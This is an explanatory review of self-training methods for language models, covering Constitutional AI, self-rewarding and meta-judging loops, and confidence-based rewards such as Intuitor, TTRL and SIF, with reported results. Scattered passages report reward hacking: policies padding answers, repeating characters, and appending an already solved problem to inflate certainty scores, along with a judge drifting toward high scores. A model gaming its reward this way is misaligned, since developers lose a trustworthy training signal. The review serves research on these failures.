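A critique that a model writes during a conversation improves one answer at best. Engineers can make improvements last by training the model on its own revisions or verdicts, but this also makes errors last, because a bad verdict then affects the probabilities behind many later answers.

### Revisions and labels from written principles

Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, wanted an assistant that declines harmful requests and explains why. Their earlier assistant often avoided sensitive subjects because the crowdworkers who labelled its training data had rewarded evasive replies. Constitutional AI, their two-stage method, replaces human labels of harm with a "constitution", a short list of principles in plain language.

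The critique stage begins with a model trained only to be helpful, which complies with most harmful requests. When a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app. The software then adds a critique request based on a randomly chosen principle, and the model writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When asked to rewrite its reply, the model advises against hacking the wifi. The loop runs four times per prompt, with a new random principle each time. The researchers then fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, along with ordinary answers from the helpful model to keep the new model useful.

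Reward models trained on human choices rated each successive revision as more harmless but less helpful. Using more principles did not raise the harmlessness scores, but it reportedly made the revisions more varied, which gives reinforcement learning more kinds of reply to try.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model writes two replies to each harmful prompt, and a feedback model compares them according to a principle. Its degree of confidence becomes the label, such as 0.75 in favour of the first reply. A reward model then learns from these labels. With q as the label and d as the difference between the two replies' scores, the usual loss for such a label is

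loss = −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d)

The loss is lowest when σ(d) equals q. A label of 0.75 gives a target score difference of about 1.1, while a label of 1 pushes the difference up without limit. Bai and colleagues found that these soft labels worked much better than labels of 0 and 1. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues therefore limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6, which caps the target difference at about 0.4. Without the cap, the policy learned to give more extreme replies.

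People and models supplied the following inputs:

| Input | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 16 for each stage | None |
| Prompts that invite harm | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Prompts for helpfulness | 135,296 | None |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | None | 182,831 |
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | None |
| Extra prompts for reinforcement learning | None | 965,442 |

Crowdworkers chatted with two models at a time and chose the better reply at each turn. At a given level of helpfulness, they judged the models trained on AI feedback more harmless than those trained on human labels of harm. The comparison favours AI feedback, though, because the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The human labels were collected before that instruction and, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, probably rewarded evasiveness.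 Human labels collected under the same instruction might have narrowed the gap.

When trained for too long, the model became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. This is a practical advantage of the method, since rewriting a principle is much quicker than collecting new labels.

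### One model as writer and judge

In Constitutional AI, the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains. Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, instead used the same model to write responses and judge them, so each round of training changes how it judges as well as how it writes.

They started with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on human-written answers and on examples of judging. The human data contained rankings of answers but no scores or reasons for them. A version of the model fine-tuned only on the human answers therefore wrote the scores and reasons, and the researchers kept those that put the answers in the same order as people had. Each later round has five steps:

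1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts modelled on the human ones.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer out of 5, three times, and the software averages the scores.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair. If their scores are equal, the software drops the prompt.
5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the resulting model starts the next round.

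Under the rubric, the model adds up points to score an answer out of five. An answer earns one point for relevance, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering the question's basic elements usefully. The fourth point requires a direct, complete and well-organised reply written from an AI assistant's perspective. The fifth requires expert knowledge and no superfluous material. The model briefly justifies the score before stating it.

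The rubric's wording strongly affects how often the model agrees with human rankings. Before any training on judging examples, it agreed on 65.1% of pairs with this rubric, which adds up points, but on only 26.6% with another five-point rubric, which describes levels of quality.

Suppose the new prompt is "How do I remove limescale from a kettle?" and the model writes and scores four answers:

| Answer | Three scores | Average | Use |
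|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Use a cleaning product." | 1, 2, 1 | 1.33 | Rejected |
| B: Boil vinegar and water, with no mention of rinsing | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | None |
| C: Full instructions, then five paragraphs about hard water | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 | Preferred |
| D: Full instructions in three sentences | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 | None |

DPO uses only the fact that C beat A. It leaves out the written reasons and the size of the gap, so a pair that scored 4.67 and 4.33 would start with the same weight as this one. Tayal and colleagues rank training methods by how much of a verbal judgment they preserve, with preference pairs preserving the least. In this example, the model also learns from a pair in which the longest answer won, although D was just as useful.

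Round 1 in the next table is the model after training on the human seed data, before any self-reward. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and the remaining percentages in the third column are ties.

| Round | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Wins and losses against the previous round | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | – | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 55.5% and 11.7% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
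| 3 | 20.4% | 47.7% and 12.5% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and preferred the later rounds by growing margins. But answers became 2.3 times as long, and both people and language models tend to rate longer answers more highly, so some of the improvement may reflect length. Tests with fixed answers showed no similar gain. From round 1 to round 3, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K and from 57.5% to 53.1% on a set of science questions.

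The model became a better judge, mainly because of the human rankings. Training on the filtered judging examples raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-reward added only another 3 points. The loop also used an outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, to help decide when to stop. After every 200 training steps, Claude 2 compared the model's latest answers with its previous ones.

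### Judging the judgments

Self-reward trains a model to write better answers, and any improvement in its judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), also from Meta and university researchers, adds training for the judging itself. The same model takes a third role as *meta-judge*, which Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) describe as a "judge of judges" in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*.

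For each prompt, the model writes seven answers and judges each one 11 times. The software picks the answer whose scores vary most, where the judge is least certain. The meta-judge then compares pairs of verdicts on that answer and decides which verdict in each pair applies the rubric more accurately. It sees each pair in both orders, and wins from the less favoured position count for more. The software converts the results into chess-style ratings and pairs the highest-rated verdict with the lowest-rated one. DPO then trains the model on these preference pairs as well as on pairs of answers.

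The method also counters the growth in length. It treats all answers above a threshold as about equally good and prefers the shortest of them:

threshold = (1 − ρ) × highest score + ρ × lowest score

With ρ at 0.4, the threshold for the kettle question is 0.6 × 4.67 + 0.4 × 1.33 = 3.33. Both C and D pass it, so D, which is shorter, becomes the preferred answer. A matching rule picks the longest of the low-scoring answers as the rejected one.

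The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After four rounds, its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-reward with the same length rule but no meta-judge reached 35.5%, so the meta-judge accounts for about 4 of the 16.5 points. Answers stayed at around 2,000 characters. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder requests, the score rose from 20.6% to 29.1%. Without the meta-judge it reached 27.3%, a difference within the margin of error. Initial fine-tuning on judging examples derived from human rankings had already raised the Arena-Hard score to 24.2%.

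It is less clear that better judging caused these gains. On pairs of answers labelled by GPT-4, the final model agreed with the labels 57.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the model trained without the meta-judge and 56.0% for the original model. In another test, each model ranked seven answers, and GPT-4 checked whether the top one was better than the bottom one. The final models with and without the meta-judge scored almost the same, at 64.5% and 64.4%.

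The meta-judge also developed a strong bias toward higher scores. When two verdicts gave different scores, it chose the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on those choices raised the average score the judge gave from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from very good ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

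Self-Rationalization also trains a judge on its own verdicts. According to Silva and colleagues, the model scores the same answer several times, giving reasons each time, then learns from pairs of better and worse verdicts. The better verdict can be chosen using a known correct score, a meta-judge or a majority vote. A known correct score is an external signal, so two systems that both use Self-Rationalization may differ in how self-guided they are.

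### Doubtful labels and shrinking differences

The kettle answers C and D are both good, so a judge forced to choose between them may do so almost at random. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) tries to stop a model from learning such choices too firmly by checking whether the previous round's model would have ranked the answers in the same order.

CREAM doesn't ask for a verdict in words, because models with about 7 billion parameters are often poor at giving one. It uses the reward implied by DPO, so an answer scores highly if it has become much more likely than it was under the initial model. The current and previous models each rank five answers in this way. Five answers make ten pairs, and the agreement between the rankings is

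τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If eight pairs are in the same order and two are reversed, τ is 0.6. The software rescales this to a consistency of C = (τ + 1) / 2 = 0.8 and trains with

loss = C × DPO loss for the pair + (1 − C) × DPO loss for the reversed pair

The reversed pair limits how far the model can separate the two answers. However, CREAM averages C over all prompts in a round and applies that average to every pair. A clear pair and a doubtful pair from the same round therefore get the same discount, although the method is meant to treat them differently.

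The table shows average accuracy on five sets of reasoning and mathematics questions. Two figures in a cell are for the first and second rounds of preference training. The outside reward model also had access to correct answers for the training questions.

| Model | Before preference training | Self-reward | CREAM | Outside reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 80.2% | 81.0%, 80.7% | 81.7%, 83.4% | 83.1%, 82.1% |
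| Llama-2 | 49.4% | 48.0%, 40.1% | 48.8%, 50.5% | 58.9%, 59.4% |

For the weaker Llama-2, CREAM prevented a fall of about 9 points but gained only about 1, while training with the outside reward model gained 10. Consistency between rounds can't make the rankings accurate if neither round's model ranks accurately. On Llama-3, consistency between successive rounds reached 0.92 with CREAM, but its rankings of answer pairs were right at most about 70% of the time.

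Where CREAM gives less weight to uncertain labels, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, try to keep the two answers in each pair far apart. As a model improves, its worst answers improve too. Over four rounds of self-reward with Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank to about a ninth of its original size, as scored by GPT-4o-mini. The direction of a DPO update depends on

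∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)

The model learns from the difference between two directions for changing its weights, one that makes the preferred answer y_w more likely and one that makes the rejected answer y_l more likely. When the two answers are nearly identical, these directions almost cancel out, so the model learns very little. The paper proves that the size of this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers.

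The fix uses an older and a newer model. The original model answers each prompt, and its worst answer becomes the rejected answer if it scores lower than all of the current model's answers. In a late round, the current model's answers to the kettle question might all score above 4, and using the original model's "Use a cleaning product" as the rejected answer would restore a wide gap in scores. The software then trains a temporary "future" model on these pairs. If the future model writes a better answer than the current model, that answer becomes the preferred answer. The current model then trains on the improved pairs.

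Each round of this method involves training twice, so the researchers compared two rounds of it with four of ordinary self-reward. Against a GPT-4 baseline, Llama-3.1-8B won 29.4% of comparisons, up from 19.7% with ordinary self-reward. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 18.1% to 35.9%, but Llama-3.1-70B improved only slightly, from 32.9% to 33.7%. Most of the benefit comes from the old answers, since using them without the future model gave Llama-3.1-8B a win rate of 29.1% after four rounds. Replacing the model's own scores with those of a separate 13-billion-parameter judge improved both methods further.

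### Judging one step at a time

A single score for a whole answer works badly in mathematics, where one wrong step can invalidate a long solution. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the model judge each step as it writes. The model proposes six candidates for the next step and compares them in pairs, which is easier than giving each a consistent score. A candidate's score is the number of comparisons it wins. The best and worst candidates become a preference pair, and the solution continues from the best. If all six tie, the software returns to the previous step.

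DPO then compares the probabilities of the two steps, given the problem and the same earlier steps. The model therefore learns from the point where two solutions began to differ in quality, whereas a pair of complete solutions mixes good and bad steps.

The method needs substantial outside help to start. OpenAI's o1 model divided 28,889 existing solutions into steps. To create judging examples, the researchers trained a reward model on PRM800K, a dataset of labels for individual reasoning steps. This model selected pairs of better and worse steps, and o1 wrote a judgment of each pair. The researchers kept the 4,679 examples in which o1's verdict matched the reward model's and stayed the same when the two steps were swapped.

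This start-up training produced most of the improvement. Across six mathematics tests, it raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 36.1% to 51.3%, and three rounds of step-level self-reward then raised it to 55.7%. Three rounds of whole-answer self-reward raised accuracy from 51.9% to 53.1%. With the 72-billion-parameter model, step-level self-reward raised accuracy from 55.9% to 60.6%, while whole-answer self-reward lowered it from 57.1% to 55.8%.

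The averages give small tests a lot of weight. Two of the six tests are competitions with 30 and 40 problems, and six more correct answers on them account for about 60% of the 7-billion-parameter model's gain from self-reward. The improvement on the much larger MATH benchmark, from 69.5% to 73.3%, is better evidence that judging steps helps.

### Writing the rubric as well

In the original self-rewarding loop, the model applies a scale that people wrote. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to write the scale as well. For every prompt, Qwen3-8B writes a rubric with about three or four criteria. Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model whose weights stay fixed, scores the answers against that rubric. The training signal therefore comes partly from the model being trained and partly from a different model.

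Training alternates between the two skills every 50 steps. While the model trains as a policy, it writes eight answers to each prompt, and GRPO uses the small judge's scores as rewards. While it trains as a rubric writer, it earns a reward for rubrics that help the judge tell a better answer from a worse one:

reward = 0.7 × (score of better answer − score of worse answer) + 0.3 × format

The format term is 1 if the judge can read the rubric and 0 if it can't. Suppose the better answer about the kettle mentions rinsing and the worse one doesn't. With the criterion "The answer is helpful", the judge might score the two answers 0.8 and 0.7, for a reward of 0.37. With "The answer tells the reader to rinse out the vinegar", it might score them 0.9 and 0.2, for a reward of 0.79. Training therefore favours concrete criteria that a weak judge can check.

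The method ranks answers without human judgment by assuming that the model improves with training. It treats a current answer as better than one the model gave 20 to 100 steps earlier. If the model picked up a bad habit in between, the method would reward rubrics that favour the habit. The paper also tests two other ways of pairing answers. In the first, the worse answer responds to a misunderstood version of the question. In the second, the better answer is written with the rubric in view. Models trained with these alternatives scored within about 1.5 points of the main version.

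The rubrics became more concrete after training. The share of criteria that were only labels fell from 21.9% to 0.3%, and the share that stated specific expected values rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. One mathematics rubric gave 80% of its weight to whether the answer reached an area of 144. To write this criterion, the model had to solve the problem first, and if it got the wrong number, the judge would reward a wrong answer.

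All the policies in the next table started from Qwen3-8B. The same small judge applied the rubrics in the first three rows, while Skywork-RM-V2, a separate reward model, scored answers directly.

| Source of the reward | Average on 12 tests | HumanEval+ (code) | MBPP+ (code) | AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoLM's trained rubrics | 69.3% | 86.2% | 68.5% | 42.2% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B's rubrics | 67.5% | 73.7% | 58.4% | 45.9% |
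| GPT-4.1's rubrics | 66.7% | 58.7% | 65.1% | 45.5% |
| Skywork-RM-V2 | 59.7% | 47.9% | 66.2% | 28.3% |

EvoLM has the highest average, but its whole advantage over untrained rubrics comes from the two coding tests, where a program could have checked the code directly. On the other ten tests, EvoLM averages 67.7% and untrained rubrics average 67.8%. Self-written rubrics would be most useful for open-ended requests, which no program can check, but the policy did worse on those than it did with untrained rubrics.

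A judge's accuracy on a fixed test may also be a poor predictor of its value in training. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a judge picks the better answer, the reward model Skywork-RM-V2 scored 86.4%, while EvoLM's rubrics with the small judge scored only 46.0%. Yet the reward model produced the weakest policy. Li and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation against a fixed reward model, whereas EvoLM's rubrics keep changing along with the policy's answers. But the untrained rubrics, which did not adapt in this way, also produced a much better policy than the reward model. Dividing the judgment into explicit criteria may therefore matter more than updating those criteria.

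EvoLM's rubrics were also useful for training a different model. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 46.9% when trained with rubrics from the frozen rubric writer, compared with 45.7% when trained with GPT-4.1's rubrics. On health questions with expert-written rubrics, rankings based on EvoLM's rubrics agreed with those based on the experts' for 58.4% of answer pairs, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4.1's. Chance agreement would be about 50%, so even EvoLM's rubrics captured only a small part of the experts' judgment.

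## Can a model's confidence serve as its reward?

Self-rewarding models write out their judgments, which small models often do badly. The probabilities a model gives to each token also measure its confidence, as does how often its answers agree when it tries a question several times. Neither signal needs a rubric or a written judgment, but both are useful for training only where confident answers tend to be right.

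### Certainty in the token probabilities

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained models with *self-certainty* as the only reward. Self-certainty measures how far the model's next-word predictions are from giving every word the same probability:

self-certainty = average over all tokens of KL(U ‖ p) = −(1 / nV) × Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V × pᵢⱼ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, V is the size of the vocabulary, U is the uniform distribution over it, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that the model gave to word j at position i. If the vocabulary contains only "odd", "silly" and "fair", equal probabilities give a self-certainty of 0. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 give 0.07, while 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.93. With 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 the value rises to 1.27, although the most likely word still has a probability of 0.90. The measure therefore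 depends heavily on how low the probabilities of the other words are.

Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, uses the GRPO algorithm but rewards self-certainty instead of correctness. If three answers to a question have self-certainties of 14, 15 and 16, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Training then makes the third answer more likely, whether or not it is correct. When every answer in a group is wrong, a reward based on known answers gives no training signal, but Intuitor still trains the model towards the answers with higher self-certainty.

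Other methods reward the model for low entropy, which means concentrating its probability on few tokens. The EM-RL and RENT methods, which He and colleagues review, average the entropy over all tokens and use the negative of that average as the reward. A variant averages the log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. RLSC instead multiplies those tokens' probabilities.

Small differences between these formulas create different loopholes. A product of token probabilities shrinks with every token, so a 10-token answer with a probability of 0.8 per token scores 0.107, while a 50-token answer with 0.95 per token scores only 0.077. In He and colleagues' experiments, this reward led to overly short answers. Averaging removes the length penalty, but a model can then raise its score by adding predictable text. Both entropy rewards led to repetition. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B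 for low entropy, it ended up writing the same character in response to every prompt.

### Certainty in a vote

*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, bases its reward on agreement between a model's answers. The model answers an unlabelled question many times, and the method treats the most common final answer as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. The model trains on the test questions, without their solutions.

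Self-consistency takes the majority answer from several samples. With nine independent samples on a question with two possible answers, the majority is right about 73% of the time if each sample is right 60% of the time, but only about 27% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Using confidence as the reward strengthens the majority answer whether or not it is correct.

When β is 1, the formula for the best policy under a drift penalty raises an answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.80 if that answer earns a reward of 1. The next vote of nine will then be correct 98% of the time if the answer is right, but only 2% of the time if it is wrong. Real updates take smaller steps, but He and colleagues proved that if the same answer keeps winning the vote and gaining probability, the policy approaches one that gives no other answer.

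When the reward comes from a majority vote, GRPO penalizes a lone minority answer much more than it rewards each majority answer. If eight of nine answers match, each of the eight gets an advantage of +0.35 and the ninth gets −2.83. On a hard problem, the ninth may be the only correct solution. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that correct answers are not always the most frequent ones, especially in complex reasoning, and that a vote discards the information in the minority answers.

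Majority voting assigns fewer wrong rewards when the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose three of nine answers agree on a wrong result, and the other six, one of them right, all differ. The five other wrong answers still correctly receive a reward of 0. *TTRL* reports that a trained model can become more accurate than the majority votes it learned from, and can come close to a model trained on the same questions with known answers. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), no formal framework yet existed for predicting when the votes are reliable.

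### Intuitor against known answers

Zhao and colleagues trained models on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with 128 problems per update and seven solutions to each. They compared self-certainty as a reward with rewards based on known answers and, for the smaller model below, on a majority vote. LiveCodeBench tests code writing, and CRUXEval tests whether a model can predict a program's output.

| Model and reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
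|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Known answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 55.3% | 63.6% | 2.6% | 17.8% |
| Known answers | 82.9% | 75.0% | 20.0% | 53.8% |
| Self-certainty | 87.3% | 75.0% | 19.0% | 57.4% |

On mathematics, rewarding self-certainty came within about 3 points of rewarding known answers with the smaller model, and matched or beat it with the larger one. The result on code is more surprising, because neither model trained on code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that rewarding the whole solution, instead of only its final answer, encourages the model to write explanations it can follow. Self-certainty's advantage in writing code disappeared with the 7-billion-parameter model. It was also absent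 for OLMo-2, an open model from outside the Qwen family, which scored 2.8% on LiveCodeBench with either reward.

Some of the improvement came from learning to answer in the expected format. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but before training it had answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. Confidence training can also prepare a model for training with known answers. Qwen2.5-3B reached 67.2% on MATH500 after one pass through the problems with self-certainty as the reward and then one with known answers, compared with 64.4% after two passes with known answers.

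The method was sensitive to its settings. With the original settings, the larger models collapsed at the start of training, and the 7-billion-parameter model more and more often solved an unrelated problem after the one it had been given. Training worked after the researchers simplified the system prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled 16 solutions per problem.

It also mattered which model measured the certainty. When a frozen copy of the starting model measured it, the policy learned after about 100 updates to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. This raised its average certainty while its accuracy collapsed. Zhao and colleagues did not see this when the current policy measured its own certainty.

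### Early gains and later losses

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, followed models through 80 updates on the same training problems. They tested self-certainty and two entropy rewards, with eight solutions per problem. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 with self-certainty as the reward:

| Model | Start | 20 updates | 40 updates | 80 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 45.4% |
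| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 49.6% |

The mathematics model kept improving, but the other four finished below their starting level. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned, got worse from the beginning. The pattern did not hold for every reward and test. Under a token-entropy reward, Qwen3-4B rose from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH500 but fell from 50.0% to 30.8% on the harder AIME 2025 problems.

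Zhao and colleagues had found that training Qwen2.5-3B was stable over two passes through the same problems, with the same drift penalty. The opposite results suggest that stability depends on finer details of the training set-up.

Zhang and colleagues' counts for Qwen2.5-3B show where the early gain came from. Before training, 291 of its MATH500 answers were right, but 31 of those were in the wrong format and earned no credit. After 20 updates, 289 were right and only one was in the wrong format. The score had risen by almost 6 points without any increase in correct solutions. After 40 updates, 261 were right. (The paper gives this figure as 235, but its own breakdown shows that 235 is the number of wrong answers.)

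Longer training on more problems also ended in collapse. He and colleagues tuned five confidence rewards separately on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using about 17,000 problems. Performance rose and then fell with all five. It declined most slowly with self-certainty and majority voting, but even the most stable settings led to collapse after about 1,000 updates. The majority-vote reward kept rising during the decline because the model's answers to the same problem matched more and more often, including when they were wrong.

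Training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 updates, whereas training on 512 or more led to collapse. The researchers suspect that a small training set changes the model only locally. After 600 updates, the model trained on 32 problems had a KL divergence of only 0.057 from its starting point, about half that of the model trained on 512.

In one test, the researchers chose 32 problems on which nearly all the initial majority votes were wrong. The model became more confident in those wrong answers, yet its scores on AIME 2024 and another competition, AMC 2023, still rose. Confidence training can apparently improve a model's general habits while reinforcing wrong answers to particular questions. It is therefore safer to use on a small set of test questions than for open-ended training.

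### Why accuracy falls

Zhang and colleagues attribute both the rise and the fall to the model's growing confidence. Before this training, a model can be underconfident. In one of their examples, Qwen3-1.7B found the right answer, then kept checking it with "but" and "alternatively" until it ran out of space. Such words tend to occur where entropy is high, so rewarding certainty makes them rarer. Their frequency in the model's answers fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 updates. At first this helps the model finish its answers before running out of space. Later the model becomes overconfident and stops considering alternatives to its first idea.

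If that is right, models with high initial entropy should gain most. Zhang and colleagues tested this by blending the weights of a base model (entropy 0.81) with those of its instruction-tuned version (entropy 0.38). Blends with up to 15% tuned weights improved clearly under self-certainty training, but a blend with 20% gained little or nothing.

He and colleagues found that entropy can't be the whole explanation. They used majority-vote rewards to train two base models and a fine-tuned relative of each. The base models started with higher entropy but collapsed sooner. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by update 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by update 200, while a version of the Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning remained stable. They argue that stability depends on how often a model's confident answers are correct. The two findings are compatible, since a base model with messy answers has more to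 gain from tidying them, even if its confidence doesn't reliably indicate which answers are correct.

Experiments on single problems support this account. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more certain of the answer it already favoured, whether that answer was right or wrong.

Instruction-tuned models can still improve. Zhao and colleagues used self-certainty as the reward and raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 43.6% to 47.6% on mathematics, compared with 49.4% when they used known answers. But a model needs some initial ability. The same training left the base version of the model near zero, probably because it could not follow the chat format.

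### Gains from random rewards

A rise in accuracy doesn't prove that the reward was informative. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and most of the Qwen model's gain disappeared on AIME 2025.

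One explanation is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with uninformative rewards makes Qwen2.5 retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning.

Another explanation is the limit that GRPO places on each update. If a token's probability can rise by at most 20%, a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Random rewards could then strengthen the model's existing habits, such as reasoning in the style of a computer program. *Checking the Checkers* also cites evidence that this effect is too small to act as a training signal, and treats the question as open. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that, under random rewards, these limited updates mainly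 change the model's entropy.

The effect also occurs in models other than Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an early version of OLMo-2 on questions made of random tokens, with rewards decided by a coin toss. As long as the prompt included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% after 500 updates. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The instruction alone seems to have made the models produce useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforced.

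Any test of a confidence reward therefore needs a comparison with random rewards. Zhao and colleagues ran this comparison on Qwen2.5-3B. The model performed much worse after training with random rewards, so self-certainty did carry useful information in their experiment. The same may not be true for a model that improves under either reward.

### How far do the repairs go?

Several newer methods are designed to make the confidence signal harder to exploit. *Co-rewarding* (2025) has three versions. One checks a model's answers to a question against its answers to a reworded version. Another labels each question with the majority answer from a teacher, a copy of the model whose weights are updated more slowly. The third combines both. Rewording can expose a mistake that depends on phrasing, and a slow teacher keeps a bad update from immediately changing the labels. Neither can correct a mistake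 the model makes however the question is phrased.

Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), which Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, addresses a weakness of average certainty. An answer can earn a high average from a few extremely confident passages. SIF therefore compares answers at several levels of certainty:

1. The software sorts each answer's tokens from most to least certain and takes the average certainty of ten groups of 100 tokens, spread over the ranking.
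2. One answer beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten groups.
3. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the others, and 0 otherwise.
4. The software leaves out answers shorter than 550 tokens, as well as any question on which all the remaining answers earned the same reward.

When a majority vote determines rewards, an answer's reward depends partly on which other answers the model sampled. Group-Marginalized Advantage Estimation (GMAE), from Wang, Liu and colleagues' *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026), accounts for this by repeating the vote with different sets of answers. It samples 32 answers and trains on 16 of them. For each of the 16, it draws up to 10,000 different sets of 15 other answers from the pool and holds a vote with each set. An answer that matches the majority in 2,000 of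 10,000 votes is treated as having a 20% chance of a reward, whereas a single vote would give it a reward of 0 or 1. GMAE then averages the advantages over the possible combinations of rewards. Averaging makes the advantages smaller, so GMAE scales them all up by a common factor, which stayed between 1.15 and 1.35.

The table gives average accuracy on 12 mathematics and science tests for SIF, and on eight tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and code for GMAE. The GMAE figures are for the version that uses the same majority vote as TTRL.

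| Model | Repair and source | Start | Intuitor | TTRL | Repair | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | SIF, Lu and colleagues | 24.7% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | SIF, Lu and colleagues | 24.0% | 34.5% | 35.6% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | SIF, Lu and colleagues | 39.2% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 45.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | GMAE, Wang and colleagues | 11.9% | 14.3% | 18.4% | 20.4% | 22.0% |
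| Qwen3-4B-Base | GMAE, Wang and colleagues | 17.2% | 24.9% | 27.0% | 28.9% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GMAE, Wang and colleagues | 27.7% | 31.6% | 34.5% | 37.1% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GMAE, Wang and colleagues | 15.8% | 18.7% | 23.5% | 25.2% | 27.4% |

SIF reduced the accuracy lost late in training, and its final models stayed close to their best. In Lu and colleagues' run with Intuitor, Qwen3-1.7B's average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between updates 30 and 80, while its accuracy on MATH validation problems fell from 73.4% to zero. Late in Intuitor's training, one model calculated that 284 / 2 = 142 but left 142 out of its list of the divisors of 284, even though it checked the list repeatedly. Rewarding the two most confident answers in each group did not prevent the collapse, and accuracy ended at 6.1%.

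SIF's gains depended on the model family. It beat training with known answers on both Qwen models, but on Llama it gained only 1.5 points and did worse than TTRL. Training without checking answers is unlikely to teach a model more about correctness than training with known answers, so SIF probably also improved how the Qwen models present or develop their solutions. The length rule explains only a small part of this, since adding it to Intuitor in a separate test raised final accuracy from 62.7% to 65.2%, while SIF reached 72.7%.

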